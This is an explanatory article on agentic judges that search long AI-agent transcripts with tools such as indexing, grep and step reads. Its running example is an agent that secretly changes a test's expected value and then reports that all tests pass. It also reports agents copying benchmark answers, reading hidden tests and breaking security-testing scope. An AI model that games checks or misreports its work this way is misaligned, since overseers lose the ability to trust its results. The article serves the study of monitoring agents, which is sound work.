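# Agentic judges that search long transcripts with tools

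## Why long transcripts are hard to judge

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It runs a command, edits a file or clicks a button, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the tools and records the exchange. This record is the transcript, which papers also call a trajectory, trace or log. It starts with the user's instruction, continues with the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and ends with the agent's closing report. A step is one action and its result, though *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also includes the agent's reasoning before the action. Some evidence of the work is outside the transcript, in the workspace (the files and folders the agent worked on and left behind) and the environment state (the condition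 of the databases, applications and files after the agent has finished).

Developers need to know whether an agent did its job so that they can compare agents and choose which runs to train on. They often use a second language model, the judge, to decide this because people read transcripts slowly. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who knew software engineering and log debugging needed 30 to 40 minutes per transcript. The judge receives the instruction, some or all of the transcript, and one or more criteria, each a single requirement to rule on. It returns a verdict, usually with a reason, and sometimes the number of the step where the run went wrong.

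Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and tells it not to change the tests. The agent works for 400 steps and produces a 600,000-token transcript. (A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one; 600,000 tokens of plain English would be around 450,000 words.) At step 212, the agent opens a test file and changes an expected value. It later reports that all tests pass. This is true, but the agent has broken the one rule the developer gave it. At an average of 1,500 tokens per step, the evidence is about 0.25% of the transcript.

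A judge that reads only the final report cannot detect faults that leave the report unchanged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a simulated support desk, planting single faults in correct runs and showing a mid-sized judge model only the user's request and the agent's last reply. For four types of fault that don't change the reply, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean originals at the same rate because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. A scripted support desk is much tidier than a 400-step coding job, so perfect scores are unlikely on real work. Judges that see only the reply would still miss such faults there, because no model can tell identical inputs apart.

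So the judge has to look at the steps, and the steps are long.

### Transcripts that do not fit

A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. *TRAIL* showed in 2025 that agent transcripts can be far too long to fit. Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 transcripts of agents working on two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of questions that need searching and several steps of reasoning, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from GitHub repositories. Four annotators marked 841 errors in the transcripts, each with a type and a location. The SWE-bench transcripts averaged about 617,000 tokens, and the longest ran past two million. The GAIA transcripts averaged about 287,000, but one reached 7.5 million. These counts include the formatting and metadata in the raw logs, so part of the length carries no evidence. Even so, 600,000 tokens is an ordinary length for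 a bug-fixing agent's transcript.

Deshpande and colleagues then gave each transcript to eight models in a single call and asked for the errors. Three of the models could not process the SWE-bench transcripts. The best of the other five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type and location of an error 18% of the time on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Scores fell as inputs got longer, with a correlation of −0.38 between input length and accuracy at locating errors.

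Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, but 22.6% of the SWE-bench transcripts were still too long for GPT-5.4's context window. Among those that fit, only 7.0% of the places GPT-5.4 flagged as errors matched a place the annotators had marked, compared with 29.2% on the shorter GAIA transcripts. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 inside their own framework, which judges each model call and tool call separately and adds a few checks on the whole run, the share that matched was 86.0% on SWE-bench and 82.3% on GAIA.

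There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software. Their measure counts how many of the flagged places were right and ignores errors the judge missed. They also give examples of the *TRAIL* annotators blaming a malformed tool call sometimes on the model that wrote it and sometimes on the tool that rejected it. But the comparison uses the same model and transcripts and changes how the transcripts are read, and a twelvefold gap on SWE-bench is hard to explain by inconsistent labels.

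### Transcripts that fit and still defeat the judge

The 7.0% is the more worrying of GPT-5.4's two numbers because it comes from transcripts that fit in the context window. A larger window would remove the overflow but may not reduce the misreading.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how judges' accuracy changes with input length. Their benchmark gives a judge two transcripts of the same task and asks which is better, so random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges scored below 50%. It fell most for language models that read both transcripts side by side, and less for scoring models that rate one transcript at a time. An input of 32,000 tokens is about a twentieth of the bug-fixing agent's transcript, and some models could already take in a million tokens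 in 2025, so input limits do not explain the drop. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, though, because the longest single transcript in the benchmark has just under 30,000 tokens, so only a few pairs can have exceeded 32,000.

Rahman and colleagues used longer runs, of up to 200 steps, and asked judges to find the step where the agent made its first mistake. Human annotators marked the answers and agreed fairly well on the step (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Of six strong models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every judge tended to err in one direction, either flagging correct runs or missing failures.

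Accuracy can fall steeply as transcripts get longer. *DeFA* (2026), a method that makes almost nine model calls per transcript to find the faulty step, named the right step in 45.8% of transcripts with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Part of this drop occurs because longer transcripts have more steps to choose from, so even a random guess is less likely to be right. Longer runs also tend to come from harder tasks. Any comparison of short and long transcripts mixes these two effects with the effect of length itself.

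The evidence that judges misread long transcripts is stronger than the evidence about why. Madvil and colleagues point to a known weakness of language models, which use material in the middle of a long input less well than material near its ends. The bug-fixing agent's forbidden edit, at step 212 of 400, is almost exactly in the middle. In their error analysis, Wang and colleagues found that judges often fail to penalise a violation at the end of a long series of unobjectionable turns. They also found judges rewarding an agent for finishing the original plan after the user had changed the request. Either error would help the bug-fixing agent, whose other 399 steps look like honest work.

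Longer text does not always make judging harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares judges on six datasets of long written output and finds no general rule that they do worse on longer texts. On one dataset, which tests subjective preferences, some models did better on the longer texts. A plausible reason is that the quality of a piece of writing shows on nearly every page, so a judge can miss a good deal and still form a fair impression, whereas a changed test value in an agent's transcript may appear only once. If so, judging gets harder as more text surrounds the decisive passage, which makes agent transcripts close to the worst case.

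### Three ways of reading

A direct judge gets the whole transcript, or one fixed version of it such as a summary, in a single call. A chunked judge reads the whole transcript in fixed-size pieces, usually with one call per piece, and a rule or a further call combines the partial verdicts. An agentic judge has tools for searching the transcript and opening chosen steps, and decides over several calls what evidence to look at before giving its verdict. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between direct and agentic judges for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

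Faced with the bug-fixing agent, the three would proceed like this:

- The direct judge would take in all 600,000 tokens at once, if its window allowed, and would have to notice a single edit among 400 steps.
- The chunked judge, with pieces of 20 steps, would make 20 calls of about 30,000 tokens each and would meet the edit in the eleventh, where it would have to recognise a forbidden change without seeing the rest of the run.
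- The agentic judge would search for edits to test files, open step 212 and its neighbours, and compare the change with the developer's instruction.

Chunked reading covers every step but can miss problems that show only across pieces. Madvil and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. Checks on the individual calls caught the invented figures and a badly formed tool call, but missed that the agent's searches had never turned up anything relevant and that it had kept repeating calls that failed. Checks on the whole run found those two problems but missed the badly formed call. Combining the results for each piece is also difficult. By default, the Deepchecks framework fails a run if any piece fails, and Madvil and colleagues concede that a harmless formatting slip can then fail an otherwise sound run.

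An agentic judge leaves most of the transcript unread, so it can miss relevant passages if it opens the wrong parts. Coverage is the share of the transcript that the judge read, and evidence recall is the share of the relevant passages that it found. The chunked judge always has 100% coverage because it reads every chunk. An agentic judge that opens 20 of the 400 steps has 5% coverage, and it finds the edit that settles the case if step 212 is among them. If it opens 20 steps around the last test run instead, its coverage is still 5%, but it misses the edit.

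### What the name Agent-as-a-Judge covers

Much of the literature on such judges uses the name Agent-as-a-Judge, which Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, traces to a 2024 framework by Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues. They used it to grade agents that write software. They objected that evaluators looked only at an agent's final outcome, and proposed giving the judge abilities like those of the agent under review, such as tools, memory and multi-step reasoning, so that it could examine the whole chain of actions.

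Yu's review had already discussed this idea alongside panels of judges such as ChatEval, in which several language models with different assigned personas discuss an answer and settle on a rating. Yu treated panels as mostly for judging finished answers, and Agent-as-a-Judge as for judging the behaviour of agents. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, January 2026) uses the one name for both. It notes that the field uses the word "agent" loosely, and it sorts the systems into three stages of increasing autonomy. The lowest stage, "procedural", includes fixed workflows and fixed discussion panels such as ChatEval. A ChatEval panel discusses the text it is given, and has neither a transcript to search nor tools for searching one.

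In November, You and colleagues published a rewritten survey under the same title, with a stricter definition of Agent-as-a-Judge. In their notation, an ordinary judge computes ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the supplied context and ŷ is the verdict. An Agent-as-a-Judge runs a loop, starting from a state s that contains x and any initial context. At each step, a policy π picks an action a based on s, the action returns an observation o, and an update rule turns s, a and o into the next state. When the loop ends, a function g turns the last state into the verdict. At least one action must gather evidence, carry out a targeted check, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check's findings.

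The last of these conditions allows panels to qualify. Reading another judge's objection counts as an action and the objection counts as an observation, so a debate in which members revise their views qualifies even if no judge opens a file. Several judges who score the same answer separately and then vote do not qualify, so the November survey's definition is narrower than loose use of the word. The definition also includes fixed procedures, in which the judge runs the same retrieval or the same tests every time and makes no choices about what to run.

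This category is too broad to be a good guide to whether search helps with long transcripts. You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with ordinary reasoning judges on three shared benchmarks and found no consistent advantage, though one agentic system was clearly ahead on RM-Bench. But those benchmarks consist of pairs of finished responses, and You and colleagues caution that such tests do not isolate the effect of gathering evidence. The results are very weak evidence about judging a 400-step transcript. The subject here is therefore the narrower group of judges that, alone or in a panel, use tools to find their own way through a transcript or the files an agent left behind.

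## Tools that make a transcript searchable

An agentic judge cannot do much with a raw log, because agent frameworks save runs in different layouts, often across several files, and mix the agent's remarks with command output. So before judging starts, a program numbers the steps, separates the agent's words from the tool results, moves long outputs into their own files and builds an index. The judge then gets a short first view of the run and a few tools for opening the rest.

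### Preparing the transcript

If the bug-fixing agent's steps are numbered, the judge can ask for step 212 and cite it in the verdict, and a person who doubts the verdict can check that step. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) built a judge that looks for harm done by agents. They numbered the steps from 0 and had the judge attach step numbers to its findings.

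Turning a run into a numbered list of steps can take some work. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected runs from four coding-agent frameworks, each with its own file layout. Their program scans a run's folder, identifies the files that record the steps, and looks for an existing parser that fits. If there is none, it writes one and keeps it for later runs. Each step becomes a record with separate fields for the action, the result, any file changes and the outcome of any check. A judge can then retrieve only the steps that changed a file, which might cut the bug-fixing agent's 400 steps to a few dozen.

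Search tools also need to separate the agent's words from the tool results. A plain text search for passing tests finds both the agent's claim that they passed and the test runner's output, but only the output is evidence. Setia and colleagues point out that the agent under audit wrote part of its own transcript, and that deleting its narration is only a partial fix because the agent also chose which commands to run. If it ran only the tests it expected to pass, the results would be real but misleading.

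Judges probably lose little by relying on tool results rather than an agent's private reasoning. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes AggAgent, which reads several agents' attempts at the same question and combines them into one answer. AggAgent works through long transcripts with the same kinds of tools as a judge, though it is not one itself. Hiding the agents' private reasoning from it lowered its average score by 2.8 points with the weakest of three models and by 0.03 points with the strongest.

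A single command can print more text than dozens of ordinary steps, so long outputs need separate treatment. In their tests, Li and colleagues cut long command outputs in the judge's prompt and kept the step records in a file on disk. Cutting is safe only if the judge can still reach the full version, because the missing lines may matter. Screenshots also take up room. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 400 everyday computer tasks, stores them as files. Its judge, called the supervisor, opens an image only when a criterion depends on what it shows.

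An index shows the judge what each part of the transcript contains. CodeTracer's index is a tree in which a step that changes the code or the environment opens a new state beneath the current one, while steps that only look at something, such as reading a file, stay under the current state. Each entry briefly summarizes the step's purpose and outcome. In such a tree, the bug-fixing agent's edit at step 212 would appear among the changes, separate from the many steps that only read files.

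Li and colleagues tested whether this preparation helps a model find the steps that caused a failure. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged steps that caused the failure) and recall (the share of failure-causing steps that the model flagged). GPT-5 scored 18.8 from the raw logs and 48.0 with CodeTracer, and used 31,100 tokens instead of 58,500. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved about as much and also used almost 50% fewer tokens. CodeTracer changes the step records, the index and the diagnosis procedure together, so the gain is not all due to the tree. A score of 48 means around half the flagged steps were wrong and about half the failure-causing steps were missed. Still, the runs averaged only 20 to 44 steps, depending on the framework, and I expect an index to matter more in runs of 400 steps.

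### What the judge sees first

The judge picks its first search on the strength of its first view, so a poor view can send it to the wrong place.

The simplest view is a list of steps. MLflow is a widely used platform for logging and evaluating AI applications. Its *Agent-based Scorer (aka. Agent-as-a-Judge)* gives the judge a tool that lists every span (a recorded unit of work, such as a model call or tool call) with its timing and place in the hierarchy. At 25 tokens a line, a list of 400 steps would take 10,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the bug-fixing agent's transcript. But if the line for step 212 is only "edit file", the judge can't tell from the list how it differs from other edits. CodeTracer's summaries help if the one for step 212 mentions the test file.

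When a transcript is too long, UniClawBench gives the judge a main transcript file that holds only the beginning and end, with a marker where the middle was cut. A separate folder holds the complete transcript in consecutive parts of 80 KB or less, split only at line breaks so that no event is broken in two. A manifest lists the range of bytes and events in each part. The bug-fixing agent's transcript would fill about 30 parts of roughly 20,000 tokens each.

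Chen and colleagues tell the judge in its prompt that the shortened view is usually enough. If evidence for a particular checkpoint seems to be missing, the judge should read the manifest and open one part. They forbid it to read all the parts, loop through them or search the folder, because that would exceed its token budget and the request would fail. A search normally returns less text than reading does, but the file stores each event on a single line and an ordinary pattern search prints whole lines. A common word could therefore bring back dozens of long tool results at once, which is probably why they ban searching. A search tool that limits its output would avoid the problem.

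The forbidden edit would be in about the sixteenth part, and nothing at either end of the run would point to it. The judge would find it only if it already had a reason to look. Missing the edit matters less for UniClawBench than it would when checking a rule about conduct, because the prompt puts finished results ahead of the exact path the agent took. Chen and colleagues found that the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matched the majority vote of three experts in 92% of 50 runs. But only about 31% of runs passed across the ten models they tested, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the experts roughly two-thirds of the time on a typical sample.

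In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present HackDetect, which checks whether agents earned their benchmark scores through shortcuts, such as copying a published solution. Fixed rules scan the transcript for events worth checking, such as a read from a private folder. For each one, they record some context and an exact pointer to the event, the lines of a file or the score. The rules are designed to flag too much, and they attach no verdict. A judge then takes one candidate at a time, along with a summary of the task's rules, a list of the submitted files and the score. It decides whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit.

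In one software run, the rules flagged an agent's access to an environment variable. The judge dismissed the flag after finding that the access came from a script the agent had written to check its own work, but the judge did count the agent's reading of the hidden tests. For the bug-fixing agent, a rule that flags every change to a test file would lead the judge directly to step 212.

Rules like these find only what the people who wrote them thought of, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge "must know where to look". On 53 hand-labelled runs from a science benchmark, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied its answer from a source, a recall of 0.76. It wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked the answer out, for a precision of 0.94. The nine misses could be due to either the rules or the judge, which will find an event the rules missed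 only by chance. A list of steps is therefore a safer start for an open question such as why a run failed, and pointers are better when the developer already knows what kind of misconduct to look for.

### Listing, searching and reading

After the first view, most judges use some version of three operations: listing what is there, searching it for a pattern, and reading a range. AggAgent, for example, first sees the number of steps, the number of tokens and the tool usage of each attempt, and can fetch the final answers with one call. Its search tool takes an attempt number, a query and an optional limit on the number of matches. The tool ranks steps by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share with the query in the same order, and returns the best five by default and ten at most. A second tool reads a range of up to five steps, given the first and last step.

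The search tool can also filter by role. The "tool" setting searches only what the tools returned, and "assistant" searches only what the agent wrote. Lee and colleagues tell AggAgent to use the "tool" setting to check whether an agent actually observed a fact, and to trust the tool's output if the agent's account disagrees with it. A judge of the bug-fixing agent could search for "passed" in the tool results to find the real test runs without also getting the agent's claims that the tests passed.

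The limits keep the judge's context small, since everything a tool returns stays in it. Five of the bug-fixing agent's steps would take up about 7,500 tokens. AggAgent searched more often than it read, which fits its instructions to find a relevant step first and then open the steps around it. This approach added 5.7% to the cost of eight attempts, compared with 41% for a method that summarised each attempt before combining them.

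MLflow offers four tools for searching a transcript. The first returns general details about a run, such as its timing and status, and the second lists its spans (recorded steps). The third takes a span's identifier and returns its inputs, outputs and other attributes. The fourth searches all the spans with a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). In MLflow's worked example, a developer asks whether a small program has performance problems. The judge checks the general details, lists the spans, and opens one that took 2.5 seconds, over the two-second limit in its instructions. The program is small enough for a direct judge to read in full, so the example shows the procedure but isn't evidence that searching improves accuracy. MLflow recommends agentic judges for exploring a new application and ordinary judges for routine monitoring, because searching is slower and costs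 more.

The tools compare as follows:

| System | List | Search | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggAgent, by Lee and colleagues | Step count, token count and tool usage per attempt | Words, with a filter by role; 5 matches by default, 10 at most | Up to 5 consecutive steps |
| MLflow | All spans, with timing and hierarchy | Regular expression over all spans | One span, by identifier |
| UniClawBench, by Chen and colleagues | Manifest of parts, with byte and event ranges | No search across all the parts | One part of 80 KB or less |
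| HackDetect, by Shao and colleagues | Candidate events and submitted files | Fixed rules, before the judge starts | A range of lines in one file |

### Why the judge can only read

Designers usually give the judge read-only access to a fixed bundle of evidence. A judge that could edit files might alter the evidence, and a second judge or a person checking the verdict would then see something different. A judge with web access could rely on pages that later change.

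HackDetect's judge has a single tool, which takes a file path, a start line and an end line and returns those lines. The tool refuses any path that leads outside the evidence folder, including paths that climb to a parent folder. The judge cannot run commands, reach the network, change files or rescore the agent's work. Shao and colleagues keep every read request and the lines it returned, so someone else can retrace the judgment without rerunning the agent. After the judge answers, a program rejects any citation of an event, file or line that does not exist.

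Chen and colleagues write similar limits into the judge's prompt, which tells it to treat the workspace as read-only and stay off the network. Their judge can also run Python to extract text from Word files, spreadsheets and databases, which gives it more ways to break these rules. Confining the judge also protects the hidden grading rules and, for some tasks, private login details in its folder. Limits in code are more dependable than limits in a prompt. When Setia and colleagues needed one version of their judge to work without the transcript, they used a single module to withhold it, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

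### Pattern search and search by meaning

Pattern search, which programmers often call "grep" after the Unix command, returns text that contains a given string or matches a regular expression. Vector search, or search by meaning, uses a model to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers (embeddings), then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Pattern search and search by meaning would each have trouble finding the bug-fixing agent's edit to the test file. A pattern search for the file's name would return the edit along with every step that ran or read the file, and it would miss the edit if the agent had made it through a script that never spelled out the name. A search by meaning for "changes the expected result of a test" could still find the edit, but many other steps that discuss tests would also be close to the query.

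Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks about facts buried in long chat histories. They tested ten pairings of five models with four harnesses: Chronos, which they built, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each pairing answered the questions with grep alone and with vector search alone. Search results either appeared directly in the model's context (inline) or went into a file that the model had to open. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers.

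When search results were returned inline, grep beat vector search in all ten pairs, by between 1.7 points (two questions) and 23.3 points. When results were put in files, vector search was ahead in five of the ten. Compared with inline results, grep's accuracy fell in nine pairs and stayed level in the other, while vector search's accuracy rose in five and fell in five.

GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI had the largest drop, from 93.1% of questions correct with inline grep to 55.2% when grep wrote its results to a file. In Chronos, the same model dropped only from 89.7% to 87.1%, so the harness must account for much of the difference. Sen and colleagues suggest that files add steps, since the model has to find the file, open it and work the contents into its answer, and some harnesses handle these steps unreliably. This is a reason for a judge's search tools to return short results inline and use files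 only for outputs too long to fit.

The case for grep is weaker than ten wins out of ten suggests. Chronos starts every question by giving the model the 15 best results of a vector search, so its grep runs also benefited from vector search. Sen and colleagues ran a second experiment, adding more and more irrelevant conversations to the history. Neither method got steadily worse. But with the full history and inline results, as in the first experiment, vector search led in five of nine pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code scored 55.2% with grep in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. A difference that large between two runs of nearly the same test makes a gap of a few points hard to trust, though the fall in Codex CLI was even larger than that difference.

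The study tested question answering over long histories, not judging. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that its questions often have answers that appear word for word in the chat, which favours grep. Agent transcripts are also full of exact strings, such as file names, commands and error messages. But a judge checking a criterion such as "the agent ignored the user's change of plan" has no specific string to search for.

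AggAgent searches agent transcripts by word overlap. Lee and colleagues replaced this search with BM25, a standard method that gives rare words more weight, and then with vector search. Across the three methods, each model's average score over six benchmarks varied by at most 2.5 points, and no method was consistently best. Being able to search again made more difference. AggAgent scored 1.0 to 3.8 points higher than the best version of a setup that retrieved passages once and gave them to a model with no tools.

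AggAgent sometimes failed even though at least one attempt had the right answer. The two benchmarks with the most such failures had 64 in all. In about one in nine of these, AggAgent did not find the decisive passage. In more than half, it found the right information but misread or ignored it.

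## How the judge searches, keeps notes and reaches a verdict

AggAgent misread or ignored the right passage more often than it failed to find it, so besides good search tools, a judge needs to choose what to look for, keep track of what it finds, and stop when it has seen enough to reach a verdict.

### The loop

Round by round, the loop with which You and colleagues define Agent-as-a-Judge in their November survey runs like this:

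1. The judge begins in a state s₀, which holds the thing under evaluation and any context that came with it.
2. In round t, it picks an action: aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ).
3. The action returns an observation: oₜ = Ω(aₜ).
4. The judge updates its state: sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).
5. It goes back to line 2 until the loop ends at round T, then turns the final state into a verdict: ŷ = g(sₜ), with t = T.

The state sₜ is everything the judge can use in round t, such as the developer's instruction, the criterion, its notes and any text it has retrieved. The policy π is in practice a language model and its prompt. The sign ~ means "drawn from", since the model may choose different actions on two runs from the same state, and the dot stands for any action it might take. Ω is whatever carries out the action, such as a search tool, and the update rule u determines how much of the result goes into the next state.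 T can be a fixed number, or the judge can choose it as it works.

For a long transcript, s₀ can't contain all 600,000 tokens, so it contains only the first view and the judge reads the rest through Ω. In the formula, Ω depends only on the action. This suits a record that doesn't change, because the same request always returns the same text. Setia and colleagues' program therefore stops the judge once it has made the same read-only call five times.

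The model usually handles several lines of the loop in one call, reading the latest result, writing a note and making its next request. Eleven retrievals therefore take 12 calls, the last of them for the verdict.

### Turning a criterion into things to look for

Before a judge can check a criterion like "the agent did not change the tests" by searching, someone has to work out what traces a violation would leave, such as file names, commands or error messages.

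In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), the people who write the tasks do much of this work. The benchmark checks whether agents doing authorised security testing stay within the client's limits. In one of its 30 tasks, the agent may look at helpdesk tickets but must not change who owns them, and it can reach the secret code it is looking for only through an internal web address that reassigns a ticket. The judge gets a rubric, hidden from the agent, that lists the forbidden places, accounts and operations, gives the exceptions, and ties each ban to a clause in the client's instructions. The judge can then search the agent's calls for the reassignment address, and can treat a plain attempt to read the restricted ticket as allowed.

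The judge still has to interpret what it finds. It reported 331 violations in runs where the agent did not hand in the code. A text search for the code would have caught only the 46 in which the agent obtained the code and then withheld it. The other runs left no fixed string to match, often because the forbidden request failed. The 331 is probably too high, since an expert who checked 50 of the flagged runs confirmed only 36. Even so, the judge found several times as many real violations as the text search would have.

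Setia and colleagues' program refuses every request for evidence until the judge has made its own list of possible violations worth checking for the task. The judge may also pursue anything else it comes across. Making the list first should keep the agent's account of events from determining what the judge checks. But Setia and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so their results don't show how much the rule helps.

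### Fixed checks, plans and searches that adapt

You et al. classify judges by how they choose their checks. Some follow a prescribed sequence, some plan their checks for each case and then carry them out, and some revise their checks as results come in. A judge can combine these approaches. For example, the one built by Setia et al. plans first and then follows up on unexpected results.

With a fixed sequence, the judge would run the same checks on every coding transcript, such as listing edits to test files and reading the last test run, so every agent would be treated the same. These checks would find step 212 but would miss a change to a settings file that the tests rely on, unless someone had included a check for it.

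A model that plans its search at the start would derive its checks from this developer's instruction. If the developer had banned new software packages instead, the model would plan a different search. The plan can still be wrong, because the model makes it before seeing any evidence. For example, if the model assumes that the agent changes files only with the edit tool, it will miss a script that changes them.

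An adaptive search can correct this. If the judge found that the agent ran a script just before a failing test began to pass, it would open the script next. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that inspect live environments, allows only one action per reply, so the judge sees each result before choosing the next action. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, follows up suspicious passages and fetches evidence again over several turns. Adaptive searches are less consistent, however, because two runs of the same judge may search the same transcript differently and reach different verdicts.

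Early evidence on planning was discouraging. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested their judge on 365 software requirements, adding its parts one at a time. When they added a planning module, which chose the judge's next actions, agreement with the human consensus fell from 90.16% to 88.52%, a difference of about six requirements. They called the procedure unstable and left it out. Because the drop was small and models have improved a great deal since 2024, this is weak evidence against planning today.

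### Searching or reading

A search covers the whole transcript with little reading but returns only fragments, while reading a range of steps shows what led up to an event and what followed. The usual advice is to search first and then read around the hits. How closely a judge follows this advice depends heavily on the model.

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) describes Gavel-Agent, a judge for grading summaries of civil rights lawsuits. It fills in a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and the settlement terms, from the court documents. The records for a case are as long as many agent transcripts, and the tools are similar to those of judges that search transcripts. One tool lists the documents, one reads up to 10,000 tokens at a time, and one searches with a regular expression and returns each match with up to 1,000 tokens of surrounding text. The other three manage the checklist.

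When a single agent filled in the whole checklist, GPT-oss 20B made about 137 searches and 30 reads per case. Qwen3 30B-A3B, with the same instructions and tools, made about ten reads per case and one search in every two cases. The best-scoring version of Gavel-Agent used Qwen3, the model that mostly read. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reading is better than searching. But a designer who tests tools with one model can't assume that another model will use them the same way.

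A judge can also compare two points in a run. Setia and colleagues turned text search off in their main experiments and gave the judge a tool that shows what appeared on or disappeared from the screen between two steps. If a harness saved a copy of the test file after every step, a judge with a similar tool could find the bug-fixing agent's edit by repeatedly halving the range of steps it has to check. Nine comparisons would be enough for 400 steps if the file changed only once.

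### Notes that point back to the transcript

Setia and colleagues' judge records step numbers for each finding and marks it "confirmed", "ruled out" or "cannot determine". Gavel-Agent stores each value with the exact supporting quote, its source document and its location. Notes like these let the judge return to a passage after it has dropped the full text.

ScopeBench requires the judge to support a verdict of "violation" with the number of at least one tool call, the clause it broke and a short reason. Caldwell and colleagues compared these citations with the calls that five people had marked as violations in 100 runs. In 74 runs, most of the five had marked at least one violation. In 70 of those 74, the judge cited at least one call that three or more of them had marked. Caldwell and colleagues had access to these runs while developing the judge, so the result may overstate its accuracy.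 Comparing citations is still a stronger test than comparing verdicts, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

Notes can also carry mistakes forward. Zhuge and colleagues tried a memory module that stored earlier judgments, hoping they would help with later requirements. They report that a wrong judgment could set off a chain of errors. Agreement with the human consensus fell by another half a point, or two requirements, which is too small a drop to establish the effect on its own, but the mechanism is plausible. The judge can later verify a specific note such as "step 212 changed an expected value", whereas a general conclusion such as "the agent respected the tests" can lead it to stop checking.

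### Keeping the judge's own context small

In the simplest version of the loop, the update rule u appends every result to the prompt. After enough retrievals, the judge is again reading a long transcript, now made up of its own search results.

Gavel-Agent avoids this by building a new prompt after every action. Each prompt contains the instructions and tool descriptions, the definitions of the items to find, a catalogue of the parts of the documents the agent has explored, a summary of what it has extracted, and a history of up to 100 tool calls. The harness keeps the full results of the latest 5 calls and shortens up to 95 earlier ones to the tool's name and a brief outcome, such as "read 3,000 tokens". However long the search goes on, the prompt holds the full results of at most five reads, which total 50,000 tokens at the maximum read size. Keeping the full results of 50 such reads would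 take 500,000 tokens.

The agent loses the contents of a passage it read six calls ago unless it made a note, because the shortened history shows that it read something but not what was there. GPT-oss made more than 170 tool calls per case with one agent, so its earliest calls must often have dropped out of the history entirely. After that, it had only the catalogue and the extracted values to go on.

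*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work among four agents to judge other agents that operate a computer through its screen. The first describes what changed at each step and the second names the screen element that each action hit, which produces a text timeline of the run. The third, Seek, reads the timeline and keeps the notes. If the timeline is enough to decide, Seek gives its verdict at once. Otherwise it picks a screenshot and asks the fourth agent one question about it. That agent sees only the question and the image, and answers in text. This can continue for at most eight rounds. Wan and colleagues report that the largest prompt is a quarter to a sixth the size of those in existing judges.

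Another experiment tested why a small context helps. Every input included the decisive screenshot, padded with either other screenshots from the same run or the same number of tokens of image noise. The related screenshots lowered the judge's score and the noise did not, so length alone wasn't the problem in that test. The judge did worse when the decisive image appeared among similar ones, and a coding transcript with dozens of edits and test runs also contains many similar entries.

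### When to stop

Clearing a run takes more evidence than labeling it a violation, because Caldwell and colleagues count a run as a violation if any one of its tool calls is a violation. The judge needs good evidence about only one call to label a run a violation, but to clear the run it must conclude that every call was acceptable, including those it never opened. It can stop soon after it finds a violation, but has no clear point at which to stop if it finds nothing.

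Most systems limit in advance how much the judge can search. ScopeBench allows the judge 30 tool calls, and an expert who checked 50 of the runs the judge had cleared found no violations. But the agents being judged could make at most 100 tool calls each, so 30 calls would cover much less of a 400-step run.

Other systems let the judge stop when it has enough evidence. In their January survey, You and colleagues describe Evaluation Agent, a judge of generated images and video that tracks how much new information each round brings and stops once it has enough. But a judge that searches for the wrong thing will also stop finding new information. In a November survey, the same group warns that signals such as sufficient evidence or agreement between judges don't by themselves show that the judge's confidence is justified.

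A hard limit can also make a judge give a verdict before it has finished searching. When Setia and colleagues ran one version of their judge on GPT-4.1, 10 of its 75 runs reached the step limit, but all 75 produced a verdict. The verdicts alone don't show which runs reached the limit, so the harness should record why each search ended.

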